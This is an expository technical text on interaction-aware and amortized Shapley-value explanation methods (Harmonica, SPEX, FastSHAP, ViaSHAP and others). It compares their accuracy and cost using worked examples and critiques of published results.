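Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores both extend the Shapley value to groups of features up to a chosen size. When the largest groups are pairs, Shapley-Taylor scores keep the 1-and-0 coefficients of single features and divide the coefficient of any group larger than a pair equally among the pairs inside it. The six points for ABC therefore add two points to each of its three pairs. Faith-Shap scores are the coefficients of the best pairwise fit under the Shapley regression weights, which force the fit to be exact on the blank and complete inputs. The table compares these scores with the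 pairwise Fourier fit, rewritten in 1-and-0 coding.

| Pairwise explanation | Starting value | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Prediction for the complete form | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 1.22 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 5 | 5 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.87 |
| Fourier | 0.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 11.25 | 0.75 |

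Two of these explanations give C a negative score, although C never lowers the model's output. The negative score only offsets the positive scores of the two pairs that contain C. A reader who saw only the single-feature scores would conclude that signing the declaration hurts the applicant.

### Harmonica and truthfulness

Zhang and colleagues estimate the Fourier coefficients with Harmonica, an algorithm originally developed for tuning the settings of machine-learning models. The analyst first decides which terms count as readable, such as those for groups of up to two or three features. Harmonica then runs the model on random masks, with each feature equally likely to be present or missing, and fits the readable terms to the outputs by least squares. As in LIME, a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients pushes small ones to zero.

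The penalty lets the fit include more terms than there are masks. A 30-word sentence has 4,526 groups of up to three words, counting the empty one, and Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 masks in their timing test on film-review sentences. They prove that the number of masks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of readable terms, but with the square of the coefficients' total absolute size. Explaining a model whose output depends on many large interactions therefore still needs many masks. The guarantee applies only if the unreadable terms are small.

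Because no readable explanation can match the model everywhere, Zhang and colleagues propose a weaker goal called truthfulness. An explanation is truthful if its coefficients on the readable terms equal the model's own. The truthful gap is the sum of the squared differences between them. For the loan model and linear explanations, the Shapley scores (5, 5, 2) imply coefficients of 6, 2.5, 2.5 and 1, while the model's are 5.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, so the gap is 0.75. Adding the squared error of 2.25 that no linear explanation can avoid gives the Shapley scores a total squared error of 3, which is an error of 1.73.

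A truthful explanation has the lowest possible average error for its set of terms, but it may still get every individual output wrong. The pairwise loan fit, for example, is perfectly truthful but wrong on every form. Harmonica is only approximately truthful because its penalty shrinks the coefficients.

The truthful gaps that Zhang and colleagues report for real data are unreliable. Their estimation formula adds up the differences before squaring, which would give 2.25 for the Shapley scores above instead of 0.75. For long film reviews, they report a gap of 0.540 for pairwise Harmonica, but a true gap can't exceed the squared interpretation error, which was about 0.003.

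### How much the extra terms helped

The interpretation errors are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues explained convolutional networks on three data sets, treating words, sentences or image patches as features. The table gives the root-mean-square errors when any number of features could be missing.

| Method | Largest group | Short reviews (words) | Long reviews (sentences) | Photographs (16 patches) |
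|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1 | 0.214 | 0.167 | 0.312 |
| LIME | 1 | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.326 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | 0.162 | 0.074 | 0.210 |
| Harmonica | 2 | 0.099 | 0.052 | 0.169 |
| Harmonica | 3 | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.157 |

On the reviews, LIME closes about two-thirds of the gap between SHAP and third-order Harmonica because it fits the outputs on masked inputs directly. LIME gives one score per feature, as SHAP does, so much of Harmonica's advantage over SHAP on this data doesn't come from interactions. Interactions matter more on the photographs, where LIME does no better than SHAP. Groups of three features add little to pairs on any of the data sets.

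Harmonica's lead over SHAP also depends on how much of the input is missing. On photographs classified by ResNet-18, a smaller network, third-order Harmonica had an error of 0.125 when at most one patch was missing, compared with 0.103 for SHAP. Harmonica had the lower error with up to two patches missing (0.126 versus 0.144) and with up to sixteen (0.132 versus 0.238). The pattern was the same for VGG-16, another image network. A likely reason is that only 17 of the 65,536 masks for a 16-patch picture remove at most one patch, so a random sample of 2,000 usually includes none of them. SHAP may therefore be better for predicting what happens when one patch is missing, despite its larger average error.

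On pictures from COCO, a data set of everyday scenes, third-order Harmonica was far more accurate even with at most one region missing, with an error of 0.018 against 0.195. Its error barely changed once four or more regions could be missing, which suggests that most of the pictures had only a few regions. If so, groups of up to three regions cover nearly all the possible interactions, and this test is much easier than the one with 16 patches.

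The best-known figure in the paper, an error "up to 31.8 times lower", comes from a version called Harmonica-anchor. It picks several random masks as anchors, assigns every sampled mask to the nearest anchor and fits a separate explanation to each group. On photographs with at most one patch missing, a single pairwise explanation had an error of 0.129. Using three explanations cut this to 0.057, and using nine cut it to 0.043. With no limit on missing patches, using three explanations reduced the error only from 0.169 to 0.149.

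Zhang and colleagues say the 31.8-fold gain of nine explanations is relative to Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradients between a blank input and the real one. But the ratio for that method in their tables is only 5.4. The 31.8 matches the ratio for Integrated Hessians, which is a related method for pairs of features and had by far the largest errors on photographs. The ratio for SHAP is 2.8.

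Another version penalizes differences between the explanations. On short reviews, a single explanation had an error of 0.099. Using five explanations reduced the error to 0.081 without the penalty and to 0.088 with the strongest penalty tested, so most of the gain remains even when the penalty limits how much the explanations differ.

Faith-Shap is a fairer speed comparison for Harmonica than SHAP or LIME because its code, like Harmonica's, ran masked inputs in parallel. On the short reviews, Faith-Shap took 538 seconds, pairwise Harmonica took 225, and third-order Harmonica took 616.

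Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on polynomials of three features, with known coefficients. Harmonica and Faith-Shap reproduced all eight outputs every time, but this is a weak test, because the largest polynomial has only seven terms. The tables also contain errors:

- The SHAP rows leave out the usual starting value, v(∅). With it, SHAP would be exact on the blank input as well as the full one, although its average error would be about the same.
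- One true output of the third-order polynomial has the wrong sign. It should be −0.449.
- Third-order Shapley-Taylor scores appear to fail on six of the eight inputs. By the definition above, they are exact whenever there are only three features.

### Finding a few interactions among a thousand words

Harmonica has to list all readable terms before fitting them. With 1,000 words, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them by assuming that the expansion is sparse, meaning only a few coefficients are large.

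SPEX begins with 256 masks in a regular pattern. With so few masks, many terms have the same values as each other on every mask, so the outputs determine only 256 sums of coefficients. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, the sum is close to that coefficient, but the method must still identify that coefficient's group of words.

To find out, SPEX reruns the same masks with certain words switched from present to missing or from missing to present. A term changes sign if an odd number of its words were switched. If switching either "never" or "fails" alone reverses the sign, and switching any other word alone does not, the group is "never" and "fails". Switching every word separately would take 900 reruns for a 900-word text. SPEX needs about 50, because it chooses which words to switch using an error-correcting code, which communication systems use to recover garbled messages. In its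 basic form, the code can identify a group if the number of words in it plus the number of misread signs is at most five.

Once SPEX has identified a term, it subtracts that term from the sums, which may leave another large coefficient on its own. SPEX uses three different patterns, so two terms mixed together in one pattern are likely to be separate in another. A 900-word text requires 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 model calls.

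Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by R², the share of variation in the model's outputs on new random masks that an explanation predicts. For the loan model, R² is 0.83 for the best linear fit and 0.96 for the pairwise fit. They tested SPEX with a small classifier on film reviews and with a three-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The pairwise column shows a least-squares fit with all the pairs, a method they considered too slow for longer inputs.

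| Input | Terms found by SPEX | SPEX | Pairwise fit | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | not run | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | not run | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | not run | 0.53 |

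SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews is unremarkable because testing every mask would take less computation. A text of up to 13 words has at most 8,192 masks, and SPEX's budget there is at least 16,128 calls. On the shorter HotpotQA inputs, the ordinary pairwise fit was slightly better than SPEX. The evidence in favor of SPEX therefore comes from long inputs, where its main competitors were linear. Its advantage there is moderate. On the longest reviews, its R² was 0.71 compared with 0.59, which corresponds to a typical error about 16 percent smaller.

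SPEX found fewer terms in longer reviews, but faithfulness also fell, so this doesn't show that long reviews have simpler explanations. With 82 terms for more than 1,000 words, the explanation leaves out most words. Some of their effects may be too small to matter, and SPEX may have missed others. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides independent support for sparsity, finding that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large and that most are close to zero.

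### Building large groups from small ones

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of model calls by using a second regularity, which they call hierarchy. When a large group of features has a large coefficient, smaller groups inside it usually do too. To measure how often this holds, they listed the largest terms in each explanation, removed one feature at a time from each group, and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. If the list were the empty group, A, B and the pair AC, only C would be missing, and the rate would be 7/8. The rate averaged above 80 percent for 20 inputs from each of two tasks, review sentiment and image captions.

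Decision trees suit this structure because each split applies only to the cases that reach it through earlier splits, so a tree builds up a large group one feature at a time. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains boosted trees to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier expansion exactly and keeps the largest terms. In the two tasks, about 200 terms were enough to match the faithfulness of the full expansion.

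ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Because training the trees also takes time, it was only about three times faster with the small review classifier and five times faster with a larger image-and-text model. Both savings depend on hierarchy, and the trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five features and no smaller groups.

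Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, can correct the difference as RegressionMSR does, by estimating interactions in the trees' errors. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. The correction doesn't always help, because the noise it adds can grow quickly with group size. For Shapley interactions, the upper bound on the correction's variance is proportional to n for pairs and to n² for groups of three, so Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

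### How many terms a person can read

Interactions are easiest to read when there are only a few. In Kang and colleagues' example "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX identifies them as a pair. They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two appearances of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction that combined both appearances with "pulling" and "lever".

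*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026), a later article by members of the same team, reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, but replacing all four words cut the failure rate almost to zero. This supports the idea that the model was reacting to the wording of the familiar puzzle. The comparison between the two explanations is uneven, though, because the second test changed twice as many words. Replacing other sets of four words would show whether this group mattered.

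Each of these examples uses one interaction, but the faithfulness figures describe explanations with dozens or hundreds of terms. A third-order Harmonica explanation of a picture with 16 patches can have 697 coefficients, and nine pairwise explanations can have 1,233 between them. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both acknowledge that interactions are hard to interpret and call for better ways to display them, but neither team tested how many terms people can use. Until someone does, it's safer to treat a list of 200 terms as a compact model of the original than as something a person can read. A reader who sees only the top five terms also needs the R² of those five, which may be much lower.

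The number of terms also depends on the coding. The loan model needs eight terms with +1 and −1 but only four with 1 and 0, and those four are easy to describe in words. Kang and colleagues search for terms in the +1 and −1 coding because it keeps small errors in the outputs small, while the 1 and 0 coding can amplify them. An analyst can convert the result afterwards and show whichever version is shorter.

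A long explanation can still be useful if software reads it. Butler and colleagues use the terms to search for the set of words whose removal would change the output most, without running the language model on every possible set. The accuracy of the predicted changes depends on which terms the explanation keeps. For the complete loan form, the pairwise Fourier fit predicts that removing the declaration would lower the output by 4.5 points, while the best linear fit predicts 1.5. The true drop is 6 points, which an analyst could find with one more model call.

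## Training a model to predict explanations

The methods described so far start from scratch on each input, even after explaining thousands of similar ones. If the word "dreadful" lowered the output for the last 500 film reviews that contained it, it will probably lower the output for the next one too. An amortized explainer learns such patterns. It is a second model, usually a neural network, that takes an input and outputs its attribution without running the explained model on many masked versions. Training the explainer takes many model calls, but each later explanation takes almost none, so the average computation per explanation falls as the explainer is used more.

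### Learning from one coalition at a time

The obvious way to train an explainer is to show it inputs together with their exact Shapley values, but analysts want an explainer precisely because they can't afford those values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train without them. FastSHAP uses the error of KernelSHAP's linear fit as the training loss for a network that outputs the scores φ_1(x), …, φ_n(x) for any input x:

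L = E_x E_S [ ( v_x(S) − v_x(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φ_i(x) )² ]

Here v_x is the value function for input x. The loss averages over training inputs and coalitions S, with the coalitions drawn using KernelSHAP's probabilities. The simplest training step takes one input and one coalition, runs the explained model on the masked input, and compares the change in output with the sum of the predicted scores for the features in S. It then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference.

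FastSHAP also makes the scores complete by dividing any shortfall equally among the features. Suppose the network outputs the scores (4, 5, 0) for the complete loan form. They add up to 9 instead of 12, so each score rises by 1, giving (5, 6, 1). The squared distance from the exact values, (5, 5, 2), falls from 5 to 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the scores further from the Shapley values.

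If the next coalition is {A, B}, the corrected scores predict 11 and the model outputs 6, so the squared error is 25. The exact Shapley values predict 10, so their squared error is also large, at 16. One coalition is not enough to determine the right scores. Over all six partial coalitions, however, the Shapley values have the lowest average squared error of any scores that add up to 12. That average is 4, so the loss never reaches zero. But because it is the minimum, a flexible enough network with enough training data approaches the Shapley values, even though they are never used as training targets.

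On three tabular data sets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model calls per input to match the accuracy of one run of the explainer. Permutation sampling with reversed orders, the strongest competitor, needed 200 to 500. These counts leave out the calls that Jethani and colleagues made during training, when they used 32 to 64 coalitions each time an input came up.

FastSHAP's usual networks have a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so they suit tables and images of one size. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to physics models that accept measurements on any grid. Its explainer predicts how importance is spread over space, and adding it up within a grid cell gives the cell's score. For a model of heat flow, the same explainer worked on an 8-by-8 grid and a 16-by-16 grid without retraining.

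### Learning from finished scores

Yang and colleagues used the more direct method for text. They calculated reference scores for 25,000 restaurant reviews using permutation sampling with 25 orders, and took similar scores for 9,815 sentence pairs from an existing collection. They then trained a copy of BERT to reproduce these scores, adding one layer that turns its vector for each token into a score. The trained explainer takes less than 50 milliseconds per text. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the reference scores on texts held back from training.

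| Method | Reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 2 orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Yang and colleagues' explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The explainer beat KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions on the reviews. On the sentence pairs, it was only slightly better than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, perhaps partly because it had fewer than half as many training examples.

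The reference ranking is itself an estimate, and its noise lowers the explainer's measured correlation with it. Dividing that measured correlation by the square root of the reference's run-to-run correlation (0.84 on the reviews, 0.75 on the sentence pairs) suggests that the explainer's correlation with the exact ranking is about 0.67 on the reviews and 0.48 on the sentence pairs. The correction raises the other methods' figures in the same proportion, so the order of the methods stays the same.

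Yang and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.0000045 for the explainer on the reviews, which can't be on the same scale as their other figures. The mean squared difference between two runs of the reference method is 0.0066, so the noise in each run has a variance of about 0.0033. No explainer can predict that noise for a new review, so the explainer's mean squared error against the reference should be at least 0.0033.

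The explainer did less well on a deletion test than on the rank correlations for the reviews. Masking the tokens it ranked highest lowered the classifier's accuracy more than masking those ranked highest by KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, but less than with 2,000. The explainer may be better at ranking all the tokens in a review than at finding the few that matter most.

### Retraining the explainer

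A trained explainer doesn't sample anything, so it gives the same scores every time, but its training is random. When Yang and colleagues retrained it on the same data with new seeds, the rankings from different versions had an average correlation of 0.76 on the reviews and 0.77 on the sentence pairs. With a tenth of the data, chosen at random each time, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.45. Two companies that trained explainers for the same classifier could therefore give a customer different rankings.

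Agreement between explainers doesn't show that they are accurate, either. If two explainers each had a correlation of 0.48 with the exact ranking and their errors were unrelated, their correlation with each other would be about 0.48², or 0.23. Their correlation on the sentence pairs was 0.77, so they must share most of their errors. Comparing explainers trained with different seeds would reveal only the errors that change with the seed.

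### Labels that are right on average

Yang and colleagues spent about three minutes of computing on each review's reference scores because they wanted reliable training labels. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that labels can be very noisy as long as they are unbiased. Let a be a feature's exact score, ã a noisy label with an average of a, and f the explainer's prediction. The expected squared error is then

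E[ (f − ã)² ] = (f − a)² + E[ (ã − a)² ]

Expanding the left side also produces a term proportional to the label's average error, which is zero. The last term is the noise in the label, which doesn't depend on f. The prediction with the lowest expected error is therefore f = a, just as it would be with exact labels.

For the loan model, suppose each label comes from a single random order of arrival, so the declaration's label is 6 in two of the six orders and 0 in the rest. If the explainer predicts c, its expected squared error is

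( 2(c − 6)² + 4c² ) / 6 = (c − 2)² + 8

which is lowest at c = 2, the exact Shapley value, although no label ever equals 2. With 600 similar forms and one label for each, about 200 labels would be 6 and 400 would be 0, and a network that treats the forms alike would learn to predict about 2. A network that memorised each form's label would reproduce the noise instead, so the method depends on the explainer generalizing from similar inputs.

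Biased labels don't average out in this way. If every label came from the order A, B, C, the explainer would learn (6, 0, 6) however many forms it saw. Covert, Kim and colleagues confirmed this by training explainers on labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, and the explainers were poor. KernelSHAP's small bias did no visible harm. Variance has a milder effect. It slows training or requires more labels, though extreme noise could still prevent the network from learning.

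The team tested explainers on photographs cut into 196 patches. Explainers trained on KernelSHAP labels were about as accurate as running KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions per photograph, roughly ten times as many as the labels had used. In a comparison with equal total computation, KernelSHAP used 2,440 coalitions per photograph, while the explainer's labels used 2,257 and the remaining computation went to training. The explainer had lower errors for every collection size tested, from 250 to 10,000 photographs. Because it reduces the noise in scores for the photographs it was trained on, training it is worthwhile even if there are no future photographs to explain. The explainer also worked on new photographs.

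This result casts doubt on Yang and colleagues' explanation for FastSHAP's poor performance on text. They had to keep two copies of BERT in memory, so they could train on only one text at a time, with 32 coalitions. They argue that this amounts to imitating KernelSHAP with 32 coalitions, which is very unstable. But a model can still learn from unstable labels if their errors average out over many texts. Training on one text at a time, with a very low learning rate, seems a more likely cause. On the photographs, Covert, Kim and colleagues found that FastSHAP was about as accurate as their own method for the same amount of computing.

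### When an explainer repays its cost

The number of explanations needed to recover the cost of the labels is

total label time / (time per explanation by sampling − time per explanation by the explainer)

Yang and colleagues' learning curve suggests that about 5,000 labelled reviews are enough for good performance. At 184 seconds each, those labels take about 255 GPU-hours. The table shows how many reviews an analyst would have to explain before the explainer saved time overall.

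| Alternative to the explainer | Seconds per review | Correlation with the reference | Reviews needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 3.5 | 0.24 | 269,000 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | about 22 | 0.60 | 42,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 33 | 0.51 | 27,500 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 123 | 0.70 | 7,500 |

The fairest comparison is with permutation sampling with three orders, because it is about as accurate as the explainer. Even that figure somewhat favors the explainer, because it assumes 5,000 training labels, while the explainer's correlation of 0.61 came from about 20,000. Producing 20,000 labels would take about 1,020 GPU-hours and raise the break-even point against 2,000-coalition KernelSHAP to about 110,000 reviews. The calculation also leaves out the time to train the explainer. An explainer is trained to imitate one particular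 model, so a company that updates its classifier every month has to reach the break-even point within the month or risk using outdated explanations.

Noisier labels could lower the break-even point considerably. With one order per review, each label would take about 7 seconds, so 5,000 labels would take 10 hours and break even with 2,000-coalition KernelSHAP after about 1,100 reviews. It is unclear whether an explainer trained on such labels would still reach a correlation near 0.6. Covert, Kim and colleagues leave the choice between many noisy labels and fewer accurate ones to future work, and say it is hard to know in advance how much computation the labels need.

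### Correcting doubtful predictions

An explainer predicts scores from patterns in its training data and doesn't check how the model responds when parts of the new input are missing. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may therefore miss important words that are rare in the training data. The explainer's accuracy also fell on a new kind of text. They trained a classifier and its explainer on restaurant reviews and applied both to film reviews, where the explainer's correlation with the reference was about 0.50. This was still slightly better than KernelSHAP with 100 coalitions, which reached 0.46 and took about 90 times as long. They nevertheless advise checking explanations for a new domain before relying on them.

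A few model calls on the new input can correct some of these errors. In what Yang and colleagues call local adaptation, the predicted scores count as one more order in permutation sampling. Adding two real orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.64 on the restaurant reviews and from 0.42 to 0.47 on the sentence pairs. With five orders, it reached 0.71 and 0.57, compared with 0.69 and 0.55 for five orders alone, so the prediction adds little once there are several real orders. (Their published algorithm adds the prediction to the m sampled orders but divides by m instead of m + 1. With two orders, this makes the scores add up to about one and a half times the right total, but it doesn't affect the ranking.)

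Counting the prediction as one order is also a rather arbitrary choice, because on the restaurant reviews it was about as accurate as three. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, choose the weight from data and make extra model calls only for inputs where the prediction is likely to be poor. For those inputs, the final scores are

λ · (predicted scores) + (1 − λ) · (sampled scores)

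If the mean squared error is 2 for the predicted scores and 1 for the sampled scores, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best λ is 1/3. The combined scores then have a mean squared error of about 0.67, lower than either set alone. The method groups inputs by how uncertain their predictions seem and finds the best λ for each group.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried two ways of finding the poor predictions. The first was to train 20 explainers with different seeds and measure how much their scores varied, which would miss any errors that the explainers share. The second was to train a separate network to predict the explainer's squared error. On two text classifiers, sorting inputs by this network's predictions worked almost as well as sorting them by the true errors. For restaurant reviews, the explainer's average squared error was 0.11, but it was below 0.07 for the half of the reviews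 with the lowest predicted errors. For a classifier of toxic text, the corresponding figures were 0.032 and 0.007.

On two of the four data sets, the sampled scores were less accurate than the predicted ones, so replacing doubtful predictions with sampled scores increased the error, while combining the two reduced it. Combining them helped the worst explanations in particular. When 20 percent of the restaurant reviews received extra calls, the worst 4 percent of explanations had a better rank correlation than the worst 10 percent had before. In one review, the explainer alone missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly marked "Better than" as a reason for the negative prediction, while the combined scores identified "not amazing".

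The extra calls still add considerable computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 12 orders for each selected text, or about 2,400 model calls for a 200-token review. If a fifth of such reviews are selected, the average is about 480 calls per review.

### Explainers for larger models

BERT is small by current standards, and more recent explainers for larger models often save computation by reading the explained model's internal state, which already contains much of the information they need. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that predicts how much each earlier token influenced the text that a language model generated. AT2 starts from the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the network draws on each earlier token. It learns from removal experiments how to use the weights from different parts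 of the network, because a plain average of them is an unreliable guide to influence. AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove many sets of tokens for every new text, with much less computation.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Seq2SHAP, an explainer for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that answers questions about images. Seq2SHAP reads the vectors from the model's middle layer and handles inputs of different lengths. As in stochastic amortization, it learned from noisy labels, here KernelSHAP estimates with 512 coalitions each. An explanation takes 0.13 seconds, compared with 23.4 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions.

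The main accuracy test compared summary scores, which measure how much the text, rather than the image, drives the answer to each question. On a data set not used to train Seq2SHAP, its summary scores had an impressive correlation of 0.989 with those from 1,500-coalition KernelSHAP. But this doesn't show whether Seq2SHAP ranks individual words and image regions correctly, and the training loss specifically rewarded matching the summary score. The task was also smaller than the model's size suggests. The team shrank most images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side and grouped the patches into about 16 regions, so a typical input in one of their tests had only about 25 features.

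With so few features, 1,500 coalitions are unnecessary for KernelSHAP. With 200, it took 3.3 seconds and its summary scores correlated at 0.994 with the reference, slightly better than Seq2SHAP's. At the speeds in the timing test, computing labels for the roughly 9,750 training examples would take about 22 GPU-hours. Seq2SHAP would save that much time after about 3,400 explanations compared with 1,500-coalition KernelSHAP, but only after about 25,000 compared with the 200-coalition version.

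Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also checked some of the Shapley axioms on 32 inputs. Pairs of features with nearly the same effects should get nearly the same scores. Relative to the spread of scores within an input, their scores differed by 0.19 with Seq2SHAP and by 0.41 with 1,500-coalition KernelSHAP. The smaller difference with Seq2SHAP would be expected if training had averaged out some of the sampling noise. For features with almost no effect, the two methods gave similarly small scores.

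### A predictor that adds up its own scores

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViaSHAP, which has no separate explainer. Its network outputs a score for each feature, and the prediction is the sum of the scores, sometimes converted into a probability. The scores are therefore complete by construction, though they need not be Shapley values.

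Training therefore minimises the ordinary prediction error plus FastSHAP's loss multiplied by a constant β, with the network itself as the explained model. To calculate FastSHAP's loss, ViaSHAP masks some features, runs the network again, and compares the new prediction with the sum of the original scores for the unmasked features. If the network predicts 6 when A is removed from the complete loan form, scores of (12, 0, 0) would have a large error, because they imply a prediction of 0.

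Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 tabular data sets without tuning any of the methods. The best version used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It had the highest average rank for accuracy, but its lead over two standard tree methods, XGBoost and random forests, was not statistically significant. With ordinary neural networks, ViaSHAP ranked below all the other methods. ViaSHAP's explanation scores were closer to the exact Shapley values than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained on the same ViaSHAP model. That comparison favours ViaSHAP, because the model was trained to make its own scores accurate.

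Raising β made the scores more accurate without harming predictions, until β became extremely large. One reason may be that, in ViaSHAP's published algorithm, training can reduce the second loss by changing the masked predictions to fit the scores. FastSHAP explains a fixed model, so only better scores can reduce its loss. With ViaSHAP, a loan model could keep its output of 12 for the complete form but raise its output for the unsigned form from 6 to 10, the value given by the scores (5, 5, 2). The explanation would then hold for more masked inputs because the model had become simpler. The prediction loss would discourage this change only if the training data included unsigned forms.

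## Deciding how much computation an explanation needs

The number of model calls needed depends on how the scores will be used. A lender that shows an applicant how much each feature contributed to a credit score needs every number to be accurate. If the lender only has to give the main reason for a refusal, it just needs to rank the right feature first, and errors further down the list don't matter.

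Suppose four features, A to D, have true Shapley values of 10, 6, 5.7 and 1, and each feature's score varies from one random order to the next with a standard deviation of 3. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate the number of samples that will separate two features as

n = (1.96 / gap)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two features' single-sample scores, and 1.96 corresponds to an error rate of 5 percent. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent.

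| What the reader needs | Difference that matters | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every score to within 0.5 | 0.5 | 139 |
| The top feature | 4 (A over B) | 5 |
| The top three, in any order | 4.7 (C over D) | 4 |
| The top two, in any order | 0.3 (B over C) | 769 |
| The full order | 0.3 (B over C) | 769 |

(The first row uses (1.96 × 3 / 0.5)², because it concerns each score alone. The smallest counts are only rough.)

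Near-ties take many orders to separate because the formula divides by the square of the gap. If B led C by 0.03 instead of 0.3, separating them would take about 77,000 orders. An analyst who can choose the length of the list should therefore use a pilot run to find a large gap and end the list there.

Even with 769 orders, the chance of a significant result is only about 50 percent, because the estimated gap falls below the true gap half the time. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes about 1,570 orders. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer of, for example, 10 percent, but a buffer of that size barely improves the odds.

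### Intervals around the scores

The simplest way to estimate the error in a score is to repeat the calculation and measure how much the results vary. After 100 orders, each score in the example has a standard error of 3/√100 = 0.3, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.6 on either side. An analyst with five KernelSHAP runs can compute an interval from the spread between them in the same way, but should multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96, because five runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

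Comparing two features requires an interval for the gap between their scores. Scores of 6 and 5 with standard errors of 0.3 have overlapping intervals, but if their errors are independent, the gap is 2.4 times its standard error and therefore significant. It is safer to calculate the gap separately in each order, because scores from one order share a fixed total, and when one is too high, others tend to be too low. In the loan model, the single-order variances of A and C add up to 13, but the variance of the gap between them is 21. An analyst who assumed independence would use 13 and draw too few orders.

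*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that give each score a credible interval. This is a range that contains the true score with a stated probability if the method's assumptions hold. Both methods fit the usual weighted linear function but treat its errors as normally distributed random noise. The intervals need no extra model calls. In tests on tabular data, handwritten digits and photographs, 95 percent intervals from 100 masked inputs contained the scores from 10,000 masked inputs 91 to 97 percent of the time for BayesLIME and 88 to 98 percent for BayesSHAP.

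A pilot sample also predicts how many masked inputs an explanation will need in total:

total = 4s² / ( π̄ · (W / 1.96)² )

In this formula, s² is the linear fit's average squared error, π̄ is the average weight of the pilot inputs, and W is the desired precision. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. If s² is 0.04, the average weight is 1 and W is 0.05, the total is 246, and halving W raises it to 984. For images of the digit 4, the estimated number of further masked inputs ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. Any fixed default will therefore use too many calls on some inputs and too few on others.

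The method treats the linear function's errors as noise. Because a linear function doesn't fit the loan model, the method would put intervals around the least-squares scores even if an analyst had tried all eight versions of the loan form and knew those scores exactly. Slack and colleagues also estimate the error of the fit. As the sample grows, the intervals shrink to zero, while the estimated error approaches the linear function's actual error.

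### Testing a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker test rankings directly. Their procedure compares the top feature with every lower-ranked one and confirms first place only if its lead over each is statistically significant. It then tests second place the same way, and so on down the ranking until a test fails. A separate test for a top-k set compares features inside the set only with those outside it, so near-ties within the set don't affect the result.

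In experiments that explained 30 inputs from each of five tabular data sets 50 times, the error rate never exceeded the permitted limit. But the tests often confirmed very little. On German Credit, with the limit set at 5 percent, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

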